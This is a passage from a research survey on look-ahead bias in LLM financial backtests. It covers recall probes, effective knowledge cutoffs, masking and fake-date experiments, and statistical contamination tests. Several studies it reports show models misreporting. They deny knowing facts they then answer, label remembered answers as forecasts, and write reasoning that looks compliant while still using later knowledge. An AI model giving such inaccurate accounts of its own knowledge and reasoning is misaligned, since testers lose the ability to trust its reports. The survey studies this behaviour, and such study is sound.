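When GPT-5 chose an "I do not know" option, it was still right on 61% of those facts in the value prompt. If it guessed at random wherever it had no memory, this accuracy would mean that it remembered almost half of the facts it had marked as unknown. Accuracy on these facts was 75% for those from before GPT-5's knowledge cutoff and 33% for later ones. For example, GPT-5 marked Intel's closing price for January 2021 as unknown and then picked the correct $55.51 as its guess. A tester who kept only the facts marked as unknown would discard about half of the earlier sample, and the rest would still be badly contaminated.

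The self-reports carry some information. GPT-5 was right on 95% of the values it reported knowing, and GPT-4o was right on only 34% of the facts it reported not knowing, which is close to guessing. But two small Qwen models reported knowing roughly 70% of the facts while scoring little better than chance.

The dated prompt cut GPT-5's claims of prior knowledge from 39% to 1%, while its accuracy went from 76% to 75%. The instruction was to answer as the model would have on the earlier date, when nobody knew the outcome, so it was reasonable for the claims to fall, but accuracy should have fallen too. Under the dated prompt, GPT-5 correctly answered 83% of the controlled facts from before its knowledge cutoff, against 39% of later ones. It labelled nearly all of its pre-cutoff answers as predictions, so a backtest would count them as forecasts. The dated prompt also left accuracy almost unchanged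 in the three other large models that Qian and colleagues tested, although claims of knowledge rose in one of them, DeepSeek-V3.2.

Newer models show a related pattern when they can decline to answer. *FinCutBench* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, four-option questions about financial facts from that year. The model was right 53.8% of the time when it had to choose an option, but answered "I don't know" 96.4% of the time when that was also allowed. A tester who saw only the second result might conclude that the model knew almost nothing about 2026.

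### Where a model's knowledge ends

Since self-reports are unreliable, testers estimate the effective cutoff from accuracy on dated questions. Qian and colleagues measure a model's accuracy on facts from 2015 to 2020 and set a threshold halfway between that accuracy and chance, so an accuracy of 77% would give a threshold of 52%. The effective cutoff is the last quarter in which accuracy, averaged over two quarters, stays above the threshold.

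FinCutBench uses a different method to date the end of a model's knowledge. It contains 9,000 questions on Chinese and US finance, 200 for each month from January 2023 to September 2026, and assigns each question to the month in which the answer became public. Li and colleagues fit monthly accuracy with a line that starts at a high level, declines, and then settles at a low one. They take the first month at the low level as the end of the model's knowledge. To check that later questions were not harder, they gave the same questions to older models released before the test period. From the first four months tested to the last four, GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell by 46.8 percentage points and that of the older models by 3.3.

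| Model | Stated cutoff | Measured end of knowledge | Benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | December 2023 | second quarter of 2021 | FinDendro |
| GPT-4o | October 2023 | first quarter of 2023 | FinDendro |
| GPT-5 | September 2024 | third quarter of 2024 | FinDendro |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | February 2025 | February 2025 | FinCutBench |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | March 2026 | March 2026 | FinCutBench |
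| GPT-5.6 Sol | February 2026 | June 2026 | FinCutBench |
| GPT-6 Astra | April 2026 | June 2026 | FinCutBench |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | June 2026 | June 2026 | FinCutBench |

Llama-3.3-70B has the largest gap in the table. Its accuracy fell towards chance ten quarters before its stated cutoff, although it still claimed to know values for dates up to early 2023. Qian and colleagues conclude that relying on the stated cutoff excludes a long period the model hardly knows. But starting a backtest in mid-2021 for that reason would be risky, because FinDendro asks for exact values, and a model that cannot give the inflation rate for June 2022 may still remember that prices rose fast and shares fell that year. Qian and colleagues themselves advise leaving a margin around the measured date and testing facts from the field in question.

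GPT-5.6 Sol's measured cutoff is four months later than the stated one. For a tester who relies on the developer's date, this is more dangerous than a measured cutoff that is too early. Part of the difference comes from how the cutoff is defined. Sol's accuracy began to fall after November 2025 and reached its low level in June 2026, so a halfway rule like FinDendro's would put the cutoff around February or March, close to the stated date. But Sol still had some knowledge of the following months, and a backtest that began in March would have included those months.

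A model's effective cutoff can differ from its stated one for several reasons. Text about the last months before a cutoff is scarce because books and academic papers take months or years to appear. Crane and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Sonnet's errors roughly doubled for most series over the year before its cutoff. Developers also use the word "cutoff" for different things. Anthropic gives two dates for Claude Haiku 4.5, February 2025 for reliable knowledge and July 2025 for training data, and the measured boundary matches the February date. The effective cutoff can also vary by subject. Sol's knowledge of industries and supply chains reached its low level in March 2026, three months before its knowledge of economic and policy news did.

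A model can also have more than one cutoff. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which scores models on dated events, found several partial cutoffs within single models and linked them to different phases of training. It also found that measured cutoffs differed from declared ones by months to years. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) estimates effective cutoffs by measuring how well a model predicts the text of documents from different dates, without asking it questions. It also found that these cutoffs differ from the reported ones.

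Later training stages could bring in newer knowledge. After a model learns from its main body of text, developers train it further on example answers and human ratings. Crane and colleagues note that the people who supply these know about events after the cutoff, and that their judgements may carry traces of those events. Lopez-Lira and colleagues see no evidence that training on human feedback extends a model's knowledge. The partial cutoffs in LLMLagBench make later additions more plausible. So does OpenAI's disclosure, cited by Li and colleagues, that it collected some of GPT-6 Astra's training data as late as August 2026, after the model's stated cutoff of 30 April. None of this evidence shows at which stage a particular fact entered the weights.

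### Recall and use

A recall probe shows that a model can produce a past outcome when asked for it. In a backtest, researchers ask the model for something else, such as a judgement on a news story, and it may or may not draw on the same memory. Gao and colleagues accept that the recall studies have established memorisation, and they treat its effect on forecasts as something to diagnose separately.

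Li and colleagues tested both recall and forecasting, using the quarterly earnings per share of 50 US companies. They first asked models for the figures, giving only the company and the quarter. GPT-5.6 Sol came within five cents or 10% of the true figure 87% of the time when the results came out before its knowledge began to fade, and 31% of the time when they came out after its boundary. The researchers then asked for forecasts of the same earnings, supplying accounts and company guidance from before the quarter began. Sol's errors were larger after the boundary, but they did not grow significantly more than those of Qwen2.5-72B, an older model released before either period. There is therefore no clear sign that memory had helped Sol's earlier forecasts.

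The result was different when four models ranked US shares and funds by expected return. Their advantage over Qwen2.5-72B shrank significantly after their boundaries, which is consistent with the use of memory. Rankings of Chinese assets showed no significant change. The later period was only three months long for three of the four models, and market conditions may also have affected the results. The earnings forecasts may have differed because their prompts were full of accounts, which could lead a model to calculate an answer that it would try to recall if asked a bare question, but the experiment did not test that explanation.

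## Experiments that change names, dates and instructions in the prompt

A tester can check whether memory affects a model's decisions by running the same decision twice with the same evidence, changing only something in the prompt that might trigger a memory, such as a company's name, the date or an instruction to ignore later events. If a model rates a set of economic figures as alarming when the prompt dates them October 2008, but unremarkable when the prompt gives no date, the difference must come from something the model associates with October 2008, because the figures are the same.

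Such experiments need no access to the weights or the training text, so anyone can run them on a commercial model, but the results are harder to interpret. A difference between the two runs shows that the date matters. Part of the knowledge behind that difference may be legitimate, because an analyst in October 2008 also knew the date and knew that a large bank had just failed.

### Telling the model to ignore what it knows

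Many backtests rely on an instruction to use nothing from after the as-of date, which is the easiest change to make to a prompt. FinDendro's dated prompt left accuracy on remembered figures almost unchanged. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested whether an instruction works any better for forecasts. They gave nine models about 470 resolved yes-or-no questions from Metaculus, a forecasting website. Around 200 of the questions had resolved before the earliest of the nine training cutoffs, so the answers could have been in every model's training data. The rest resolved after the latest cutoff. The prompt told the models to use only knowledge from before 1 January 2023. If this instruction kept the models from using what they had learned about the older questions, their Brier scores on the two groups would be similar.

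The instruction closed only 48% of the gap between the groups. It worked best on business questions, where it closed 91%, and worst on politics and geopolitics, where it closed 33%. Li and colleagues suggest that knowledge of heavily covered events such as elections is harder to suppress, which fits the finding that models remember the share prices of large companies best.

Asking the models to reason step by step before answering did not reduce the remaining gap. For the six standard models, it was 0.064 when they answered directly and 0.067 when they reasoned first. The gap was larger, at 0.086 and 0.097, for the three models whose developers had used reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to make them reason at length. Yet an automated check found that more than 98% of the written reasoning from each group made no reference to later events. A tester who finds nothing suspicious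 in the reasoning has therefore learned very little about the forecast. Li and colleagues attribute the larger gaps to reinforcement learning, which may reward a model both for the right answer and for reasoning that looks compliant, but this is a guess based on three models from three developers.

Metaculus forecasters found the later questions only slightly harder, scoring 0.243 on them and 0.232 on the older ones, counting only forecasts from the first two weeks of each question. But those people had current news, whereas a model that obeyed the instruction would have to forecast everything from January 2023. Some of the remaining gap could arise because 2025 is much further from that date than 2023 is. Scores also worsened abruptly at each model's own cutoff, by about 0.13 for GPT-5.1 in September 2024 and about 0.17 for DeepSeek-V3.2 in January 2025, which is better evidence of memory.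 On questions from the last quarter of 2024, between those two dates, DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 a worse 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions whose answers neither model could know. The conclusion that the instruction fails is more certain than the exact figure of 52%.

An instruction to ignore knowledge can also fail when that knowledge has nothing to do with dates. Some companies use LLMs to simulate survey respondents, including people who have never heard of the product in question. In *Can LLMs Ignore What They Know?*, Lee, Lee and colleagues (2026) had five commercial models play such people and rate obscure but real items, such as food additives and little-known brands, on a scale from 1 to 7. No rating is correct, so the researchers paired each item with an invented one that looked similar. For example, they paired psyllium husk, a real supplement, with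 "Psyllyer humb". Someone who knows neither should rate them about the same.

Real items with a good record scored 0.32 points higher than their twins, even though the prompt stated that the person had never heard of the item. In a separate check on 24 of the real items, two of the models each answered 96 questions about whether they knew the item and never said yes. For items with a bad record, the average difference was close to zero because two opposite effects roughly cancelled out. Real items scored 0.36 points below their twins on questions about the known hazard, such as how safe a household chemical is, but 0.44 points above them on less direct questions, such as how likely the person was to buy from a company.

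Lee and colleagues chose that grouping after seeing the data, and they had no human respondents for comparison. A real name may simply sound more plausible than an invented one, since "husk" is a word and "humb" is not. 0.32 is also small compared with the difference of at least 2.8 points between good and bad items when the same models played experts. Even so, the models' denials were a poor guide to their ratings.

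### Changing the date

In *Fake Date Tests*, Eliseev and Seleznev (2026) gave models the US interest rate, growth and inflation at a past date and asked for a forecast one year ahead. One version of the prompt gave the real date, such as 15 May 2005. The other gave the same figures but changed the date to 15 February 2030. Both versions included an instruction to use no knowledge from after May 2002, three years before the real date. A model that followed this instruction would use no information specific to 2005 or 2030, so its forecasts should be the same for both dates. The researchers drew 100 forecasts from each version at 80 quarterly dates between 2005 and 2025 and compared the distributions. All three models, Kimi-K2, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V3.1, failed the test on all three variables.

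The forecasts under the real date and the 2030 date differed most around the financial crisis of 2007–2009 and the pandemic of 2020. The prompt for November 2008 gave growth of 0.8%, inflation of 3.7% and an interest rate of 1%. Under the real date, the models mostly treated these figures as the start of a recession and gave low forecasts. Under the 2030 date, they treated inflation as the greater risk and gave higher forecasts. DeepSeek's explanations under the real date often mentioned no actual event and looked sensible, so only the comparison with 2030 gave a reason to doubt them.

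This test detects violations of the instruction, which are not quite the same as look-ahead bias. When Kimi-K2 broke the rule in the November 2008 prompts, it often cited events from between 2005 and 2008, such as the interest-rate cuts, which a forecaster in November 2008 would have known about. Eliseev and Seleznev therefore ran a second test, in which the instruction allowed all knowledge up to the real date. The models failed again, which could be due to look-ahead bias or to what Eliseev and Seleznev call context bias, which arises because the model has detailed information about a past period that it will not have about the real future. Occasionally a model's explanation showed look-ahead bias, as when Qwen3 referred to the sharp fall in oil prices in late 2008 and early 2009 in a forecast dated August 2008.

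The year 2030 itself might also affect a model's forecasts. Eliseev and Seleznev checked this by varying the date among years whose events could not be in the models' training data. The forecasts usually changed much less than they did between the real and fake dates, although Qwen3's growth forecasts varied with the month.

Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, separated the effect of the date from the effect of other clues. The benchmark contains 258 monthly snapshots of the US economy, from January 2005 to June 2026, each limited to figures published by that month. For every snapshot the model writes eight trading hypotheses, each with a direction, such as bullish (expecting a rise) or bearish (expecting a fall). Each snapshot comes in four versions:

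- The revealed version includes the date and the surrounding context.
- The date-only version keeps the date but removes other context that would identify the period.
- The masked version removes both.
- The wrong-date version attaches a date 66 months away from the true one.

Jia measures the bearish gap, which is the share of bearish calls in 11 crisis months minus the share in 36 calm months. The crisis months come from the financial crisis, the start of the pandemic and the inflation of 2022, and the calm months are all of 2013, 2014 and 2017. Some gap is reasonable because economic figures are worse in a crisis. The effect of the date is therefore the gap in the date-only version minus the gap in the masked version. For example, if the gap is 30 percentage points with the date and 5 without it, the effect of the date is 25 points.

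The wrong-date version shows whether the model follows the date or the data. For example, figures from April 2014, a calm month, might be dated October 2008. Jia measures the gap in bearish calls between crisis and calm months twice on the same answers, first sorting the months by their false dates and then by their true ones, and subtracts the true-date gap from the false-date gap. A positive result means that bearish calls follow the false date rather than the figures. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the largest result in the benchmark, at 49.5 points. In the most affected models, at least 86% of the answers mentioned the false year.

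| Model | Effect of adding the date (points) | Wrong-date effect (points) | Correct year named from masked data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 21.5 | 16.1 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.6 | 45.0 | 95% |
| DeepSeek v4-flash | 41.6 | 30.9 | 95% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 38.3 | 49.5 | 20% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 19.3 | 18.1 | 9% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 6.3 (not significant) | 1.6 (not significant) | 18% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −4.7 (not significant) | 0.8 (not significant) | 18% |

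The date triggers a model's knowledge of the period, such as the belief that late 2008 was a time of failing banks and falling markets, rather than its memory of what shares did next. If models were repeating remembered outcomes, the date should matter most in the months whose outcomes they recall best. Jia examined four models and found no such pattern. The date mattered where recall coincided with a crisis, but good recall of an ordinary month had no effect. Llama 3.1 70B recalled outcomes better than chance up to its stated cutoff, yet adding the date had no measurable effect on its hypotheses. Removing every month with a memorised outcome from a backtest could therefore still leave a model's knowledge of the period in place.

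Only part of that knowledge is hindsight, despite the benchmark's name, because people living through October 2008 already knew it was a crisis. The date-only version measures a mixture of what people knew then and what they learned later, and the design cannot separate the two.

All six models that Jia assigns to the 2026 generation showed both effects, as did four of the five from 2025. None of the three 2024 models with usable results did. Size does not explain the difference. Adding the date raised the gap by 23.7 points in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B but had no significant effect in Qwen3-30B-A3B, an earlier model of similar size from the same developer. But newer models were also trained on newer text. Among the 12 models with a measurable effective cutoff, those that reacted to the date were exactly those whose knowledge reached May 2024 or later. Jia leaves open whether the training method or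 the text is responsible.

Jia also ran a placebo test, repeating the comparison in months after the models' cutoffs, where no leakage is possible. Adding the date changed the share of bearish calls by no more than about 7 percentage points in either direction. This result is reassuring, but the placebo test doesn't exactly match the main test because it compares overall shares of bearish calls rather than crisis months with calm ones.

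Other clues can matter more than the date. In GPT-5.4-mini, adding the date widened the bearish gap by 14 points, and restoring the rest of the context widened it by another 19. A researcher who compared only the revealed and masked versions would have attributed the whole increase to the date.

The result can also depend on the numerical precision of the model's weights, which providers often reduce to save memory. For Qwen3.6-27B, the date effect was 19 points with 8 bits per weight and 17 with 4 bits, but only 6 with 16 bits, which was not significant. The effect was smaller at 16 bits because the model already had a larger bearish gap in the masked version, which had no date. Jia does not claim to know why. The wrong-date effect persisted at all three precisions. Two testers who run the same model at different precisions could therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the date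 matters.

### Hiding the company's name

The practice of hiding names in LLM backtests goes back to Glasserman and Lin. They asked GPT-3.5 whether news headlines were good or bad for a company's shares, first using the original headlines and then using versions with "Blahblahblah" in place of the company's name and products. A simulated strategy bought shares after good news, bet against them after bad news, and held each position for about a day. The headlines from January 2015 to September 2021 fell within the model's training period, so they expected the strategy to earn more with the original headlines over those years.

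The strategy earned less when the headlines included names. On headlines collected from the web, it made an average of 0.25% a day with names and 0.31% without them. On Thomson Reuters headlines about large companies, it made 0.11% with names and 0.14% without. Only the Thomson Reuters difference was significant at the 5% level. The returns are before trading costs.

Glasserman and Lin attribute this to the distraction effect, in which general knowledge about a company interferes with the model's judgment of the news. When a headline announced that Pfizer would buy Allergan for $160 billion, GPT-3.5 called the news bad for Allergan, but it called the same news good when Allergan's name was hidden. The shares rose 6%, then fell 15% when the deal collapsed six months later. If the model remembered the collapse, it remembered correctly, but a one-day trade on its answer would still have lost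 money. Names also led to larger losses. On the web headlines, the average loss was 2.42% when the model was wrong with the name and neutral without it, and 0.97% when it was wrong without the name and neutral with it.

Specific memory of the next day's return can only help, so Glasserman and Lin conclude that the harm from distraction outweighed the benefit of memory. Their comparison measures only the net effect, so look-ahead bias could still be large if distraction was even larger. Distraction can also continue after the training period. On later Thomson Reuters headlines, the strategy made 0.06% a day with names and 0.12% without them, a difference just short of statistical significance. If the difference is real, hiding names could be useful in live trading as well as in backtests.

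Replacing a name leaves other clues in place. In one example the algorithm hid "Microsoft" and "Xbox" but left the name of the game "Halo Infinite". In the merger headline it hid only Allergan, so the text still showed that Pfizer was paying $160 billion. Engelberg and co-authors developed a more thorough procedure called entity neutering, described in a seminar abstract from the Universidad de Chile. One LLM masks identifying terms and paraphrases the text, a second LLM tries to name the company, and the process repeats until the second LLM fails. In a sample of more than 500,000 financial news articles, ChatGPT and other models then identified the company no more often than chance. Among the articles whose company they could not identify, the sentiment of the original and neutered texts matched more than 90% of the time and predicted returns about equally well. *Named Entity Swapping for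 Metadata Anonymization in a Text Corpus* (2025) presents a variant that exchanges names and similar details between texts instead of blanking them out.

Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *From Knowing to Doing*, hid names and dates in a trading test on the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese shares. The models received only prices, trading volumes and measures derived from them. The software replaced every share code and date before the models saw them, including those in the results of data tools.

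Masking changed the reasons the models gave. With real share codes, Step-3.5-Flash justified one purchase by describing Kweichow Moutai as a "liquor leader", although the data contained no company descriptions. With invented codes, it cited only returns, volatility and similar figures. Hiding only the dates left most of the descriptions of companies in place, so the codes seem to have triggered them. When the model received share codes and its account status but no market data, it traded if the codes were real and held cash if they were invented.

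The effect on returns was much smaller. Over ten periods of about two months each, masking lowered GPT-5.5's median return from −0.15% to −1.43%, Doubao Seed 2.0's from −2.97% to −4.07%, and Claude Opus 4.7's from −0.40% to −1.44%. Step-3.5-Flash did slightly better with masking when it had the same tools. Losing a useful memory could cause a fall of about one percentage point, but so could losing legitimate information, and some of the fall may be noise because the three-model comparison had only three runs per period. Masking also more than tripled Claude Opus 4.7's trading activity, so it changed the model's strategy as well as removing a memory.

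A good return under masking does not prove skill either. In a longer masked run, from January 2024 to April 2026, five of ten models beat the index's gain of 37%, and the best, Qwen3.6-Plus, gained 85%. Zhu and colleagues split each return into a part explained by the overall market, a part explained by broad styles such as favouring recent winners, and a remainder due to the choice of individual shares. That remainder was 0.2 percentage points for Claude Opus 4.7 and negative for the other nine models.

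### Clues that survive masking

Masking protects a backtest only if the model cannot work out what the tester has hidden. Zhu and colleagues gave ten models 200 masked snapshots each and asked them to identify the share and the date. The best models named the right share 3.0% of the time on the first guess, against 0.3% by chance. With five guesses, the best result was 10.2%, against 1.4% by chance. The best models therefore did seven to ten times better than chance, although Zhu and colleagues call the remaining leakage negligible. GLM-5.1 placed the date within seven trading days in 16% of cases, against 1.9% by chance. No model got both the share within five guesses and the date within seven trading days more than 1.5% of the time. An agent in a long run also sees the same invented codes day after day, which gives it more information than a single snapshot.

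Counting leakage only when a model identifies both the share and the date is too strict if, as Jia found, a rough idea of the period is enough for the model to bring in a crisis story. Economic figures often reveal the period. Since 2005, for example, US unemployment has come close to 15% only in the spring of 2020. Given the masked snapshots in HindsightBench, GPT-5.5 named the correct year for every month up to the end of 2024, and Claude Sonnet 5, DeepSeek v4-flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so at least 95% of the time. Neutering a news article until no model can name the company does not prevent models from identifying the period either, because the article may still describe a recognisable moment.

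A model that can work out the date when asked may not do so when making a decision. DeepSeek v4-flash could date almost every masked snapshot, yet stating the date in the prompt still widened its bearish gap by 42 points. If the model had already been using the date it could infer, stating it should have had little effect. Masking can therefore reduce the influence of memory even when the model is able to infer the masked date. Jia treats estimates based on masked data as lower bounds, because masking removes the cue that triggers the model's knowledge but leaves that knowledge in the weights.

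### Legitimate information that masking removes

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Anonymization and Information Loss*, object that masking can remove information a model needs to interpret the news. An announcement of 10,000 layoffs may signal deeper trouble at a struggling retailer but cost control at a profitable technology firm. Once a tester has masked the company's name and the number, the two announcements read the same.

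To measure how much information masking removes, Wu and colleagues used transcripts of companies' earnings calls from after GPT-4o-mini's cutoff, so the model could not remember what followed. The model estimated from each transcript how likely the company's credit rating was to be cut. Estimates from the original transcripts predicted actual cuts over the next year better than estimates from masked ones. This held whether the masking used simple placeholders or the procedure of Engelberg and co-authors. When a regression included both the original and masked estimates, the masked ones added nothing significant.

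Leaving the numbers, or the names of companies and people, unmasked recovered more of the lost accuracy than leaving place names unmasked. Wu and colleagues attribute part of the loss to missing evidence and almost 60% to passages that the model still cited but judged differently after masking. Sentiment from original news headlines also predicted returns better than sentiment from masked ones, contrary to what Glasserman and Lin found with an older model.

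Masking lowers a model's score by removing helpful memories and legitimate information, and raises it by removing distraction, so the difference between the original and masked scores combines all three effects. For example, if memory adds 5 percentage points to a model's accuracy, legitimate knowledge of the company adds 3, and distraction subtracts 6, perfect masking would lower accuracy by only 2 points, although the look-ahead bias is 5.

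According to Wu and colleagues, Engelberg and co-authors interpret the difference as an upper limit on look-ahead bias. Lost information alone would make that limit too high, but still valid. Distraction can make it invalid, as the invented example shows. Surviving clues can too, because they leave some of the bias in the masked score.

One remedy is difference-in-differences, in which the tester repeats the comparison on data from after the cutoff and subtracts the post-cutoff difference from the pre-cutoff one. This assumes that names inform and distract the model as much after the cutoff as before it. Wu and colleagues made a related check on the credit forecasts and found that neither the original nor the masked estimates were significantly more predictive before the cutoff. There was therefore little sign of look-ahead bias in that task, although their pre-cutoff period was only a year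 long.

Glasserman and Lin's averages show how unstable such a calculation can be. With Thomson Reuters headlines, including the names lowered the daily return by 0.03 percentage points during the training period and by 0.06 afterwards, so names did relatively better when memory could help. With the web headlines, including the names lowered the return by 0.06 points during the training period and raised it by 0.05 afterwards, so names did relatively worse when memory could help. The later period had only 314 trading days, and neither of its differences was significant at the 5% level.

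## Statistical tests for memory in a set of forecasts

Masking a name or changing a date in the prompt may change the decision for reasons unrelated to memory. A tester can instead leave the forecasts as they are and check whether accuracy is higher where the model's memory is stronger. This comparison tests whether memory affected the forecasts, which a recall probe alone cannot show.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2025) proposed a test of this kind in *A Test of Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* and revised it substantially in June 2026. Their Kodak case shows why a tester needs many forecasts. Llama-3.3-70B recalled the share's rise from the name and date alone. Given the headline from the day before that rise, "Kodak Triples on Loan to Make Covid-19 Drug Ingredients", the model called the news good. But the headline reports that the price had already tripled, so a reader with no knowledge of the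 next day might well have said the same, and the model may not have needed its memory to reach this verdict.

### The Lookahead Propensity test

For each forecast, the tester also runs a recall probe, asking whether the company's closing price went up or down on the date of the outcome. The model must reply "up", "down" or "unknown", and the software reads off the probability of each reply. Lookahead Propensity (LAP) is the sum of the first two:

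LAP = P(up) + P(down)

If the three probabilities are 0.70, 0.10 and 0.20, LAP is 0.80. It measures how far the model commits to an answer, right or wrong.

Gao and colleagues write the outcome as μ + ε, where μ is the best forecast that the text allows and ε is the surprise, which nobody could have predicted. A contaminated forecast contains part of the surprise:

forecast = μ + γ × L × ε

L is the strength of the memory, measured by LAP. The loading γ is how much the memory affects the forecast. If γ is 0, memory has no effect on the forecast, even if the model remembers every outcome.

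The forecast error is then (1 − γL)ε, and the expected squared error is (1 − γL)² times its value without memory, the same quadratic form as in the convex-pull law of Zhang and Stadie. With a loading of 0.5 and a memory strength of 0.8, γL is 0.4, and the squared error falls to 36% of that value. Suppose the text justified a forecast of 0.2% and the share rose by 3.2%. The surprise is 3.0 percentage points, and memory moves the forecast to 1.4%. The error shrinks from 3.0 points to 1.8, and its square from 9.00 to 3.24.

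A tester can observe LAP but not μ, ε or γ, so the test has to be indirect. It uses a regression with an interaction term, the product of LAP and the forecast:

outcome = β₁ × forecast + β₂ × LAP + β₃ × (LAP × forecast) + error

The coefficient β₃ measures how much more strongly outcomes move with forecasts as LAP rises. If no memory passes into the forecasts, they should predict outcomes equally well at every level of LAP and β₃ should be zero, so a positive β₃ indicates contamination.

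The main application uses 91,357 Bloomberg headlines about US companies from 2012 to 2023. Llama-3.3-70B rated each headline good (+1), neutral (0) or bad (−1) for the share price. Each step up this scale predicted a next-day return 0.21 percentage points higher. LAP averaged 0.41, but it was 0.001 or less in a tenth of cases and 0.999 or more in another tenth.

The ratings predicted returns better when LAP was high. A one-step increase in the rating corresponded to a return 0.14 points higher at a LAP of 0 and 0.30 points higher at a LAP of 1. An increase of one standard deviation in LAP added 0.067 points to the effect of one step, about a third of the overall effect. The interaction had a t-statistic of 3.64, above the conventional significance threshold of about 2. Controlling for the model's confidence in its rating did not change the result, but this control could not remove much because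 confidence was close to 1 for nearly all headlines.

Gao and colleagues also checked that the recall answers contain real information. In the half of the sample with higher LAP, and with no headline in the prompt, a certain "up" predicted a return about 0.6 percentage points higher than a certain "down". This difference is statistically significant but small. Half of all daily returns in the sample were below −1.0% or above 1.1%, so accurate recall of each direction would have separated rises from falls by far more. Many of the confident answers must have been guesses. This fits Qian and colleagues' finding that the same model kept answering that it knew figures from periods where its accuracy had dropped to chance.

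The second application uses 106,994 quarterly observations from 2006 to 2020. The model read the start of each earnings call and rated, from −1 to 1, whether the company would cut or raise its capital expenditure. A rating one point higher predicted a ratio of investment to assets 0.55 percentage points higher two quarters later. This predicted increase was 0.065 percentage points, or 12%, larger when LAP was one standard deviation higher (t-statistic 2.01). The evidence is more limited here because the model usually answered "unknown". In every year, at least 93% of the recall probes gave a LAP below 0.2, so the result depends on a small share of cases.

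### What else could produce a positive coefficient

Gao and colleagues treat a positive coefficient only as a one-sided sign of contamination. The coefficient does not estimate how much a backtest score would fall without memory. The 0.14 points at zero LAP could be read as the true effect of the headlines, and the rest as inflation, only if LAP measured memory exactly and the headlines with no recall resembled the others in every other respect.

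A coefficient of zero does not rule out memory either. In the proof by Gao and colleagues, the slope of outcomes on forecasts is 1 without memory and greater than 1 with it, but the slope does not rise steadily as memory gets stronger, because leaked surprises also increase the variance of the forecasts, which eventually lowers the slope. Suppose the surprises have 100 times the variance of the predictable part, which is plausible for daily share returns, and the loading is 0.5. By their formula, the slope is 1 at a memory strength of 0, about 5.5 at 0.2 and about 2.4 at 0.8. The formula fits ratings with only three possible values loosely, but heavy contamination could in principle produce a coefficient near or below zero. Gao and colleagues state the steady rise as an assumption, which testers can check by estimating the slope separately at different levels of LAP.

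The test also assumes that only memory makes forecasts more predictive where recall is high. Heavy news coverage could violate this assumption. A major event generates many articles, which makes the day easier to recall. It also moves the share price further, so a correct "good" or "bad" corresponds to a larger return even if the reader has no memory of the event. Kodak is an example of both effects. Company size may have the opposite effect, because the prices of large, closely watched companies tend to reflect news quickly, which leaves less to predict the next day. The regression allows each company its own average return, but it assumes the same relation between news and returns for all of them.

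A placebo test on later data should reveal such a problem, because companies still get coverage after the cutoff but the model has no memory of outcomes from that period. Gao and colleagues repeated the regression on 7,568 headlines from 2024, after the model's stated cutoff. Each one-step increase in the rating still predicted a return 0.44 points higher, but the interaction was no longer significant (t = 1.06). They take this as confirmation that memory caused the earlier result.

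The placebo test is weaker than it looks. LAP was almost zero in 2024, with a standard deviation of about six millionths, so there was very little variation in recall for the regression to measure. Multiplying the placebo coefficient by that standard deviation gives 0.058 points, nearly the same as the 0.067 from the earlier years. The estimate is insignificant largely because the sample is a twelfth the size of the earlier one. The same calculation for the earnings calls gives 0.09 points after the cutoff, compared with 0.065 before it.

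In the later earnings sample, the difference between P(up) and P(down) significantly predicted investment (t = 2.98), although the model could not have remembered any of the outcomes. The recall probe can therefore pick up something other than memory. Here it was probably some lasting trait of the companies, because the sample was too short to compare each company with itself, and the regression instead compared companies within broad industries.

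The test requires token probabilities, which open-weight models provide but many commercial services do not. In HindsightBench, Jia instead used the frequency of each answer over 20 attempts. Jia treats the interaction as undefined when recall varies as little as it did in the 2024 placebo.

### Membership inference and its limits

The 2025 version of the test measured memory by membership inference, a family of methods for estimating whether a text was in a model's training data. Gao and colleagues took the 20% of tokens in a headline to which the model assigned the lowest probabilities, and averaged the logarithms of those probabilities. Text from the training data usually contains fewer very improbable tokens than text that is new to the model.

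This score still varies after the cutoff, so it allows a better placebo test. For Llama-2 and headlines from September 2023 to December 2024, the interaction was negative and insignificant. The estimate for the training period was significantly higher (p = 0.033) in a test that ignores that estimate's own uncertainty. An effect of coverage alone would probably have persisted after the cutoff, so the difference is some evidence for memory.

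In the 2025 version, the extra predictive power of familiar headlines with Llama-3.3 came from the smallest fifth of companies, and the interaction was negative among the others. Yet Lopez-Lira and colleagues found that GPT-4o's recall of share prices is worst for small companies. Familiar wording may therefore reflect something other than memory of the outcome.

In *MemGuard-Alpha* (2026), Roy, Misra and colleagues tried to use membership scores to remove contaminated trading signals. The first version, from March 2026, reported a Sharpe ratio of 4.11 and a 49% improvement from the filter. They later found serious errors in their backtest, withdrew those claims and rewrote the paper to explain why the method fails.

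They had scored 42,800 prompts about 50 large US companies, using five membership methods and seven open models with cutoffs between October 2019 and March 2024. A combined score perfectly separated dates before and after each model's cutoff, but only because one of its inputs was the distance between the date and the cutoff, which they had also used to define the two groups.

A fairer comparison holds the date fixed and tests whether scores for the same prompt can identify which models had that date in their training period. With the best methods, 99% of the time the prompt scored as more familiar for a model that had the date than for one that did not. Most of this reflected general differences between the models. For example, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters assigns a higher probability to almost any text than the much older GPT-2 does, and it also has a later cutoff. After Roy and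 colleagues adjusted for each model's usual scores, the figure fell to between 49% and 54%, which is about chance.

TinyLlama still seemed to show real detection when examined separately. Its scores ranked a date from before the cutoff above a later one 93% of the time over the whole period, but only 38% of the time within three months of the cutoff. Memory should produce a visible change at the cutoff, so a slow drift in the scores over the years is a more likely explanation.

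The corrected backtest shows how easily such a filter can appear to work. The first version charged trading costs to the unfiltered strategy but not to the filtered one. It also treated dates about three weeks apart as consecutive trading days, which inflated every Sharpe ratio by a factor of about 4.5. For 57% of the combinations of share and date, the filter excluded no models. After the corrections, the Sharpe ratio was 0.37 for the filtered strategy and 0.22 for the unfiltered one. The difference was significant on one test but not on another. Simply leaving out the worst model gave a Sharpe ratio of 0.38.

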